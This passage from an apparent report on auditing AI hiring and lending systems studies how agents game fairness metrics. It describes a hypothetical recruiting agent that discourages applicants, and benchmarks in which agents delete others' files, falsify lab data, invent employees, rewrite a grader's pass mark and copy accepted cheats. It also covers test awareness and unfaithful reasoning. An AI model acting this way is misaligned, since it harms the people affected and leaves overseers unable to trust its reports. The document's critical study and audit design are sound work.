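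Earlier work that Verma and colleagues cite found that an auditor's prior knowledge can help under certain conditions if it is private. For example, an auditor who knows from other records which applicants are well qualified might become suspicious if the tool's answers don't match those records. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can supply matching answers.

A second source of data is useful here too. Suppose the auditor collects real decisions from 60 randomly chosen applicants, without the company knowing whom it has asked, and compares them with the answers the tool gives in the audit. If the company changes 5% of its answers for real users, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

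1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> = 0.95.

In the example with 2,000 people, changing 5% of the answers could widen the gap by up to 10 points. A company that wanted to avoid detection would have to change far fewer. This check works only if the tool gives the same answer to the same input, as the pymetrics models did, and the company records every version change, because an ordinary update would also produce mismatches.

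### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Defenders of laws like New York's can reply that even a poor audit reveals something. More than half of the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and the public would probably have seen few of these audits without the law. The reports also let researchers find out what was wrong with the audits. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

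The law may also have discouraged some employers from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even though the city had not yet penalised anyone. This is an improvement only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters.

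The reply is right about bad results that employers publish. A ratio of 0.6 for a particular job gives applicants, lawyers and the employer a reason to investigate. The reply is much less convincing about good results, because missing data, pooling and selective publication can all produce a good ratio for a biased tool. A weak audit can do harm if a customer or a court treats such a ratio as clearing the tool of bias. The law would reveal more if it required every employer that uses scoring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a report with the city giving results by employer and job. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, which would also stop employers from replacing an old audit unnoticed.

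### Duties in other places

Other US states have not copied the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Illinois employers must also tell people when they use AI, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, due to take effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but also to prefer tests they expect to pass.

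Colorado and the European Union planned broader duties, but neither set appears to be in force yet. Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to assess their systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to start in January 2027.

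The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The software's makers will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and design the software so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The makers will generally carry out the required assessment themselves, without an outside auditor.

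## Giving an AI agent a purpose to pursue

The hiring tools that auditors examine under New York's law score applicants. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools, can do much more of a recruiter's job. It could write the advertisement, decide where to place it, answer questions from people considering the job, rank the applications and send the employer a weekly report.

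A scoring model predicts one target variable, and an official or a fixed rule turns the prediction into a decision. An agent looks for any action that advances its goal. Because it deals with people before they apply, it can change who is counted in the measure used as evidence. It often also reports on its own success.

### Four ways to reach a ratio of 0.83

Suppose an employer tells a recruiting agent to advance strong candidates to interview and to keep the adverse impact ratio above 0.8. In each of two groups, 100 people want to apply. If they all applied, the agent would advance 30 from group A and 15 from group B, a ratio of 15% / 30% = 0.5. So it tells the 40 weakest candidates in group B that their chances are poor, and they don't apply. The agent then advances the same 15 people from group B, but out of 60 applicants, so the group's rate is 25% and the ratio is 0.83.

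If *a* and *b* are the numbers of people the agent advances, and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> the numbers who apply, the ratio is

(*b* / *n*<sub>B</sub>) / (*a* / *n*<sub>A</sub>).

A scoring model affects only *a* and *b*. The agent can change all four numbers, which gives it several ways to meet the target.

| What the agent does | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
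| Makes no change | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Advances 10 more people from group B | 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Advances 12 fewer people from group A | 18 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Discourages 40 people in group B | 30 of 100 | 15 of 60 | 0.83 |
| Attracts 66 unsuitable people from group A | 30 of 166 | 15 of 100 | 0.83 |

People in group B benefit only if the agent advances more of them. But that means interviewing people the agent ranks lower, which conflicts with its other instruction. Discouraging the 40 doesn't conflict with that instruction, because the agent would have rejected them anyway.

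The method works only if the agent discourages group B more than group A, though the employer might call this honest advice that saves people time. If the agent gave the same advice to the 40 weakest candidates in group A, it would advance 30 of 60 there and 15 of 60 in group B, and the ratio would return to 0.5.

The hypothetical lender whose website warned off people with short credit histories improved its ratio in the same way, but a person had to write that warning. An agent could find the same method by trying different replies and watching the ratio. If the agent's weekly report gives only the ratio, the employer may never learn how the agent met the target.

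### When the objective omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when an agent's objective covers only some of the things a person cares about. One of their examples is a platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, but attention and screen space are limited, so their squares cannot add up to more than 100.

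Well-being is very hard to measure, and the platform includes only revenue and engagement in the objective. The table shows the agent's path from an invented starting point, assuming no amount can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

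The objective rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. A platform that only checked at the middle stage would conclude that the objective worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the loss has no limit. Whatever the agent's objective omits, and however low a level of value one names, the agent eventually pushes the total value down to that level or below. The proof requires that:

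- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between them;
- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough;
- the agent keeps improving the same objective as far as it can.

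The table does not meet the third condition, because its floor of zero stops the loss at 14.1. The recruiting agent does not meet the fourth, because its employer set a threshold instead of asking for the highest possible ratio. A threshold limits the damage but does not prevent it, since the agent still needs to discourage 38 people to pass 0.8 and has no reason to continue after that.

The paper also proposes remedies. One is to require the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. The recruiting agent, for example, would not be allowed to influence who applies. But an institution cannot easily list everything it has omitted. Another is to revise the objective regularly. This works if the agent does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond, and if people can still switch it off. If the agent might be wasteful,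 the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

### When an agent can exploit a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the total reward that a policy can expect. A proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, *π* and *π*′, for which

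*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π*′) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π*) but *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π*′) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π*).

Suppose the employer's goal is to interview more people from group B. Discouraging 40 people gives a ratio of 0.83 and 15 interviews for the group, while advancing five more people gives a ratio of 0.67 and 20 interviews. The ratio is hackable because the policy that scores higher on it leads to fewer interviews for group B.

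Leaving part of a task out of an agent's reward does not always let the agent earn more by doing the task less well. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, a plan that earns more reward never leaves fewer rooms clean than a plan that earns less. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning that one room to cleaning the other two.

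The condition is much stricter for an agent that can choose its actions with any probabilities. A proxy is then safe from hacking only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Suppose the proxy gives two actions a weight of 1 each, while the true reward gives them weights of 1 and 2. If the agent takes the first action 0.03 more often and the second 0.02 less often, and spends the rest of its time on actions that earn nothing, the proxy rises by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01. The same problem arises among policies that score close to the maximum, because the agent can still make small changes of this kind.

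If the agent must instead choose from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, there is always some proxy that it cannot hack. This is true even after excluding proxies that rank the policies exactly as the true reward does and proxies that treat them all alike. Restricting what an agent may do can therefore prevent hacking that careful wording cannot. If the recruiting agent could decide only how far down a fixed ranking of group B to go, with everything else held constant, the ratio would rise only when more people from that group advanced.

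These theorems apply to rewards that add up step by step. The recruiting agent's reward is a ratio, which does not add up this way, so only the definition applies to it directly. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The agent may never find a harmful policy even if one exists.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also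 sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report. Like the recruiting agent, it met its target in a way that harmed people the target did not mention.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested conditions closer to those inside an institution. They gave 12 models 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. The share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20 (Gray Swan's highest figure is the same by coincidence). Nine of the 12 had rates of at least 25%.

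In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One model decided without evidence that these were probably data entry errors and overwrote all 25 results with lower numbers.

In the two tasks about employment, models committed serious violations in 10 of 24 runs as a hiring assistant and in 5 of 24 as an evaluator of workplace diversity. The diversity task required at least 30% of leaders to come from under-represented groups, and its instructions gave the wrong location for the staff records. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview did not search for the real file. It exceeded the target by inventing 50 employees, with 70% of the leaders from under-represented groups.

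Softer wording did not reliably prevent such behaviour. Each task had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only described it as desirable or important. Out of 473 pairs of runs, models broke the rules under both wordings in 109 pairs, only under the order in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30.

Li and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke violations, and AI models judged the results without human checks, so the rates do not predict how often deployed agents misbehave. Evidence from real use is weaker still. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 87 as faking a metric. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection cannot show how often these problems occur because it does not count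 the tasks that went well.

### How acceptance spreads cheating

An institution may run many agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026) studied such agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

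When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. The difference came from one sentence Vaid had put in the teams' instructions, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

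Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more than rejecting cheats, especially before any cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case.

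All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Recruiting agents could plausibly behave similarly if their shared log showed a discouraging reply next to a ratio of 0.83 and the word "accepted", but this is untested.

### Writing a better objective

The theory and the experiments suggest four rules for an institution that gives an agent a purpose.

#### State the final outcome and the baseline

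The employer could count everyone who contacts the agent, whether or not they apply. Discouraging 40 people in group B from applying would then leave the ratio at 0.5. The agent could still raise the ratio by advancing fewer people from group A, so the employer also needs a baseline. If human recruiters used to advance 15% of group B and the agent advances the same share, group B's chances haven't improved, even if the ratio is higher.

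*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy and doing worse on the true goal than an existing baseline policy did. By that definition, the recruiting agent is reward hacking if the recruiters used to advance 20% of group B, but not if they advanced 15%. An agent can avoid reward hacking in this sense by only matching the old policy, so an institution that promised an improvement should ask for more.

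Kentucky's bail reform supports the rule, since Albright could see most of the new racial gap only by comparing judges' final decisions with decisions from before the law. The choice of which outcome to measure also matters, because the use of money bail fell much more than detention did.

#### Name the people who bear the errors

For the recruiting agent, these include qualified people who never apply because of what it told them. The employer could require that the agent not discourage qualified candidates from any group more often than recruiters did. The employer could also contact a sample of people who enquired but did not apply.

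Meta's global averages are an example of what happens without this rule. They could not show who bore the mistakes after the company changed its policy in 2025. EU law requires error rates for each official language, which is better, but this helps only speakers of those languages. Naming the people affected protects only those someone thought to name, so the list needs regular revision, as the objective does.

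#### Keep the evidence measure apart from the objective

If the agent works to raise the ratio, the employer needs other evidence, from records the agent cannot edit, that hiring has become fairer. The clinical trial agent could change the data that determined its success.

An agent's own account is not enough to establish whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

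The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs is a good test of this rule. Its racial gap stayed hidden while the industry judged such products by how well they predicted cost, which is what they were built to predict. Obermeyer's team found the gap using separate medical records.

An independent measure becomes part of the agent's objective if the employer keeps adjusting the agent until that measure looks good. Telling agents about a measure's faults helps. When Vaid added a note that the test contained an error, the share of agents that copied a cheat fell from 86% to 44% for one model, though only from 95% to 81% for another.

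#### Allow "do not deploy" as a result

An agent needs permission to report that it cannot meet a target honestly. The clinical trial agent could have invited the 30 eligible patients and reported a shortfall, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. The employer must treat such a report as useful work, because an agent told that every shortfall is a failure is again under pressure to cheat.

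The institution needs the same freedom to decide against deployment. Amazon abandoned its résumé tool and Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, but both went back to human decision-makers who may also have been biased. An institution that decides not to deploy a tool should therefore examine the human decisions it will rely on instead.

### Whether better models need less careful instructions

A more capable model may infer that an employer who asks for a ratio above 0.8 wants fair hiring, and that discouraging applicants would defeat that purpose. If so, specifying the purpose carefully might matter less over time. The low rates for the best models in Gray Swan's tests are consistent with this.

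Li and colleagues also found a case in which greater capability helped. In a medical task, a target rewarded cheap diagnostic plans for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever. Qwen3.6-27B left out a CT scan to stay within the budget. The larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered the scan, although this meant missing the target.

But greater capability also helps a model find loopholes. In another task, at least 85% of students had to pass an assessment. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, ran the grading program and accepted the real result of 71%. The larger gpt-oss-120b read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different values until every student passed. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which ordered the CT scan, also invented 50 employees.

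Much of the difference in how often models commit violations seems to come from training. Violations fell from one generation to the next in five of nine model families and rose in four, though only two of the changes, both increases, were clearly larger than chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and "not just raw capability".

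AI agents can also understand an instruction and still not follow it. Eleven of the models that Li and colleagues tested broke the rules at least once. When the researchers gave each model a log of its own actions and asked it to judge them, seven of the 11 rated at least 82% of their violations as unethical. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research group that studies risks from advanced AI, reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while citing them in their reasoning.

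A more basic problem is that an institution's intent may not match its stated purpose. An employer that mainly wants to avoid scrutiny may be satisfied with a good ratio however the agent achieves it. A model that correctly infers this would have more reason to discourage applicants. Inferring intent more accurately helps applicants only if the employer really wants fair hiring, or if the model's training leads it to refuse methods that harm applicants.

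### Where the comparison with institutions fails

An institution that games a measure gains customers, approval or protection from lawsuits, but an AI agent gains none of these. The agent's tendency to game a measure comes from its training and instructions, so a fine can affect its behavior only if the developer or the company using it responds by changing that training or those instructions. The company using the agent can also benefit from gaming that none of its staff ordered or noticed.

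People also avoid some actions at work that no instruction forbids. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI agent's objective with an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. Human workers fill some of the gaps by considering the consequences of doing what their community thinks is wrong. A recruiter told to raise the ratio would probably know that steering one group away from a job is wrong, and could lose a career over it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers must build an equivalent into AI systems, because it will not arise by itself.

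In other ways agents are easier to study and correct than institutions. A researcher can rerun an agent with one sentence changed, as Vaid did, but nobody can rerun a company's year of hiring under different instructions. An employer can also apply a corrected instruction to every copy of an agent at once, without retraining a department or overcoming its habits.

The same uniformity spreads mistakes further, as it does with shared hiring models. If hundreds of employers rent the same agent and give it the same target, its copies could all learn to discourage the same kinds of people, and a yearly audit might happen only after thousands of those people had given up.

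## Auditing AI agents against the purpose they were deployed for

A yearly audit of interview rates would miss a recruiting agent that talks people out of applying, because those people never enter the data. The agent can also treat people unequally when it searches for candidates, summarises their files, ranks them or reports the results. An auditor who tests only the final decision learns only how the agent treats the candidates who remain at that stage.

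Small gaps also build up along the way. Suppose an agent works in five steps, and at each step the share of group B that gets through is 95% of group A's share. Each step easily passes a four-fifths check, but the ratio for the whole task is

0.95<sup>5</sup> = 0.77,

which fails it. Gaps can cancel out too, so that a good overall figure hides unequal treatment in particular jobs.

### An equal hiring rate in Barcelona

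Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. Its analysts search TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up shortlists, which is much of what a recruiting agent would do. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records of people considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. An audit that compared only overall hiring by sex would therefore have missed the gaps in particular types of job. For full-time jobs, the shortlisting rate was 9.0% for women and 11.9% for men, a ratio of 0.76, while for part-time jobs the ratio was 1.03. Women also did worse in mid-salary jobs, though not in the lowest-paid ones.

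Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether employers, the platform or the analysts caused these gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, and the agency kept no record of the keywords its analysts used, the people the platform left out, or the reasons for rejecting anyone. An AI agent could log all of this as it works, so it would be easier to audit than the analysts if the employer shared the log.

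### What to record at each step

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, recommends evaluating each stage separately, because even a perfect ranking cannot help a qualified person the search missed. The table applies this idea to agents that recruit staff or process loans.

| Step | What could be unequal | Record an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
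| Interpreting the request | A preference, such as an unbroken work history, becomes a strict requirement | The original request beside the agent's list of criteria |
| Searching | The agent overlooks people with unusual job titles, or income from several small jobs | Search terms, sources, and a sample of what the search left out |
| Contacting | Some groups get slower or more discouraging replies | Every message, including those to people who never applied |
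| Summarising | The summary omits strengths or adds suspicions | The summary beside the original documents |
| Filtering | Missing information counts as failure | The reason for every exclusion, with "unknown" kept separate from "no" |
| Ranking or recommending | Equally qualified people get different scores | The full list with scores, and the model version |
| Reporting | The totals leave out people who gave up | Raw records from which someone else can recalculate the totals |

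The records should also show which company's software carried out each step. Hiring systems often combine parts from several vendors, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that this makes the source of a bias hard to isolate.

### Foreign-sounding names on a bank statement

An experiment on mortgage assistants shows how bias can enter before anyone decides on a loan. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that loan officers had asked a chatbot about applicants' bank statements and loan forms. In one part, they inserted a deposit labelled only with "ACH CREDIT" and a sender's name, then asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin.

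| Sender's name | Deposits marked as possibly foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

A loan officer who relied on these answers might ask some applicants for extra documents or doubt their savings. The usual paired test changes only the applicant's name, so it would not detect this effect, which depends on the names of people who send the applicant money.

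Toles and colleagues reduced the problem by having the models rate their confidence in each deposit and keeping only the most certain answers. The average gap between English and non-English personal names fell from 58 percentage points to 33. For one model, GPT-5.5, it fell to zero because the model no longer marked any of these deposits as foreign. This treats the names equally, but such a model might also miss money that comes from abroad.

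The researchers used only ten personal names per language and did not follow the deposits through to a loan decision. Some of the researchers work for Tidalwave, which develops AI for mortgages and helped fund the research. Still, the gaps were large and appeared in all seven models.

### Equal averages and arbitrary decisions

An agent can also treat groups almost equally while its decisions about individuals depend on incidental differences in wording. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this with US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

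Priest held back 1,000 complaints for the final test. Older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better on these, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For GPT-5-mini, at least one of the 36 versions led to a different decision about money in 23% of complaints.

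These results are compatible because opposite changes cancel out in an average. If rewording 1,000 complaints took a refund away from 30 people and gave one to 30 others, the refund rate would stay the same even though 60 people would get a different answer.

Two other models checked the rewrites for important factual changes, and one found them in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged rewrites barely reduced the disagreement for GPT-4o-mini. The systems did respond to the facts, since deliberate changes to them moved decisions at least 49 times as much as style did.

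Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class, but it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. Priest warns that a firm could tune a system in its own favour and still pass an audit of group rates.

The study used artificial writing styles and had no correct answers to compare against. It also had no human baseline, and two human complaint handlers might disagree more than 6% of the time. But a company that deploys an agent to make decisions consistent should measure whether they are, and group averages can't show that.

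### Equal decisions and unequal internals

Even when a paired test finds no gap, the model may process the two applicants differently before giving the same answer. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for such differences in Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model whose internal calculations anyone can inspect and change. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and location, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model had to answer with a single letter for approval or denial.

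The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different answers, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, as one would expect from chance. Its confidence in its answers did not differ by race either.

The researchers then compared the numbers that represent each application inside the model. At each of the model's 48 layers, or stages of processing, they calculated the average difference between the Black-name and white-name versions. The difference grew from almost zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, it was about 1% of the size of the full representation.

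To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's calculations. If **h** is the representation at some layer and **μ** the average difference there, the altered version is

**h** + *α***μ**,

where *α* sets the strength. They took 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white names, and pushed those 32 towards the Black-name average. In some of the middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushes in the opposite direction had little effect, and no push turned many denials into approvals.

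The same intervention in the late layers, where the difference was largest, also had little effect. But when the researchers took the difference from a late layer and added it at a middle one, a quarter of the maximum strength was enough to overturn all 32 approvals. They conclude that the model keeps a signal related to race that could affect its decisions, but normally suppresses it.

This is evidence that the signal can influence a decision, but not that it influences ordinary decisions. The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the two kinds of name, or roughly 40% of the size of the representation. Pushes based on differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that race matters here. But those differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same number probably gave a weaker push.

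The direction also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, approvals of applicants with Black names were the easiest to overturn. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result because the interventions made its answers incoherent. The study covers three fairly small models and one kind of decision, so it doesn't support a general claim that models that look fair have a hidden bias against Black applicants. One can also argue that a model that reads names will inevitably represent them differently, and that only its decisions matter.

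A model's decisions can change when conditions do. Tripathy and Buckmann found that new instructions or a little extra training could bring out a racial gap in Gemma. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found that ordinary details about an employer brought back gaps that a simple prompt had closed. For auditors with access to a model's internals, an internal test is therefore most useful as a sign that they should try more conditions.

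### When a model recognises the test

An auditor also needs to know whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. Recent models usually recognise a comparison of identical applicants as a fairness test, but Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the recognition rate depends on how the researcher asks. When the applicants' qualifications varied, the models mentioned a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time. Given a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of these requests, but also for 74% of similar requests in which race did not vary.

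A model can also distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal in six open models that separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of recognising a test, and the signal's strength barely predicted which answers did. Test questions also differ from real conversations in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

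The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some scenarios after Anthropic made it less likely to say it was being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and acting differently, though it studied behaviour in depth in just one model.

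None of these experiments measured gaps in hiring or lending, so they give no reason to assume that a model that recognises a fairness test is faking fairness. Still, Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. An auditor can reduce this problem by making test cases resemble ordinary work and comparing the results with real decisions.

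### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, one model's explanations never mentioned the race or sex that had changed its decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions in seven models that made decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that altered decisions more than chance would explain. They counted a detail as unmentioned if the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

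In one loan example, the researchers changed a sentence about the applicant's religion and kept the finances the same. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

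Most of the unmentioned effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Those related to sex favoured women, and those related to race favoured minorities. Some models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Using an unmentioned factor is not always unfair, and changing one detail can accidentally change others. To check their method, the researchers told a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method caught 85% of them.

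An explanation that cites an applicant's religion is therefore a good reason to investigate, but one that omits religion is only weak evidence that it played no part. Openness does not guarantee fairness, since Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic factors much more than the other models and still had biases. Auditors may not even see the full reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) often had only a summary of it, or nothing.

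### An audit design

An audit of an agent could combine six parts. Researchers, companies and regulators have tried some of them on other systems, but no one is known to have applied all six to a deployed agent.

| Part | Failure it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and baseline fixed in advance | IntelliVision advertised "zero" bias without saying what it meant | Tried in hiring experiments |
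| Paired tests across the whole task | Upstart's monitor tested the lending model but not the marketing | Partly tried |
| Undisclosed measures | Amsterdam's correction widened a gap for parents that the city had not checked | Proposal |
| Samples of live decisions | Amsterdam's corrected model did well in tests and badly in its pilot | Tried in Barcelona and Amsterdam |
| Follow-up of people refused | Lenders never see the good payers they turn away | Proposal for agents |
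| An auditor the deployer cannot choose alone | New York employers hire their own bias auditors | Tried at Upstart and by a UK regulator |

#### Fix the purpose and the baseline

Before deployment, the employer states what the agent should improve, for whom, and compared with what. The best baseline comes from randomly assigning applicants to the agent or the old process. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments of this kind. One randomised which applicants the company invited to an AI interview, and the other randomised whether recruiters saw the AI's report. The managers who interviewed candidates later didn't know which group each candidate belonged to.

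The main cost is the number of people required. Suppose recruiters advance 30% of group A and 20% of group B, while the agent advances 30% and 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point improvement at the usual 95% confidence level, the employer needs about

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² = 2,400

people from each group under each process, or 9,600 in all. (The numbers in brackets are *p*(1 − *p*) for the four rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen levels of confidence.) A small employer could not manage this alone. An employer could also cheat by choosing its most biased office as the baseline, but not if it randomises applicants for the same jobs in the same months.

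#### Send matched applicants through the whole task

The auditor creates pairs of applicants who differ in one respect. Each applicant contacts the agent, asks questions, submits documents and waits for a decision, and the auditor compares what happened at every step. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes a partial version of this test, in which matched résumés go through software that extracts their contents and then ranks them.

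Auditors can reduce the number of queries they need by using earlier answers to choose later questions. In one test of this method, on a model that inferred people's occupations, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) needed about a fifth of the 1,748 queries that a conventional sample required. But with an agent, each query is a whole application, which may also take up the time of real staff. The auditor has to repeat the tests to allow for arbitrary variation, and again after a model update, since Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias can change between model generations.

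A company could handle applicants it suspects are tests more carefully than real ones. Auditors can make the tests less obvious by varying the applicants' qualifications, and can compare the results with a sample of decisions about real applicants. They should also plant a known bias in some of the results to check that the analysis detects it.

#### Keep some measures secret until afterwards

If the employer knows every group and measure in advance, it can improve results on those and neglect the rest. The auditor could publish the general standard, such as equal treatment of equally qualified people, but keep some of the groups, documents and test cases secret. A regulator could hold a sealed list of the measures so that the auditor can't choose them after seeing the results. Priest took a similar precaution by registering the main hypotheses and recording a digital fingerprint of the final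 sample before generating any test texts.

Keeping the list of measures secret is less fair to the company, which may object to failing a test it could not prepare for. The auditor must also keep devising new measures, because they lose their value once the company has seen them. The company could game this part of the audit by obtaining the list or guessing it from earlier audits, and a hostile auditor could fill the list with measures that the agent is likely to fail.

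#### Sample live decisions

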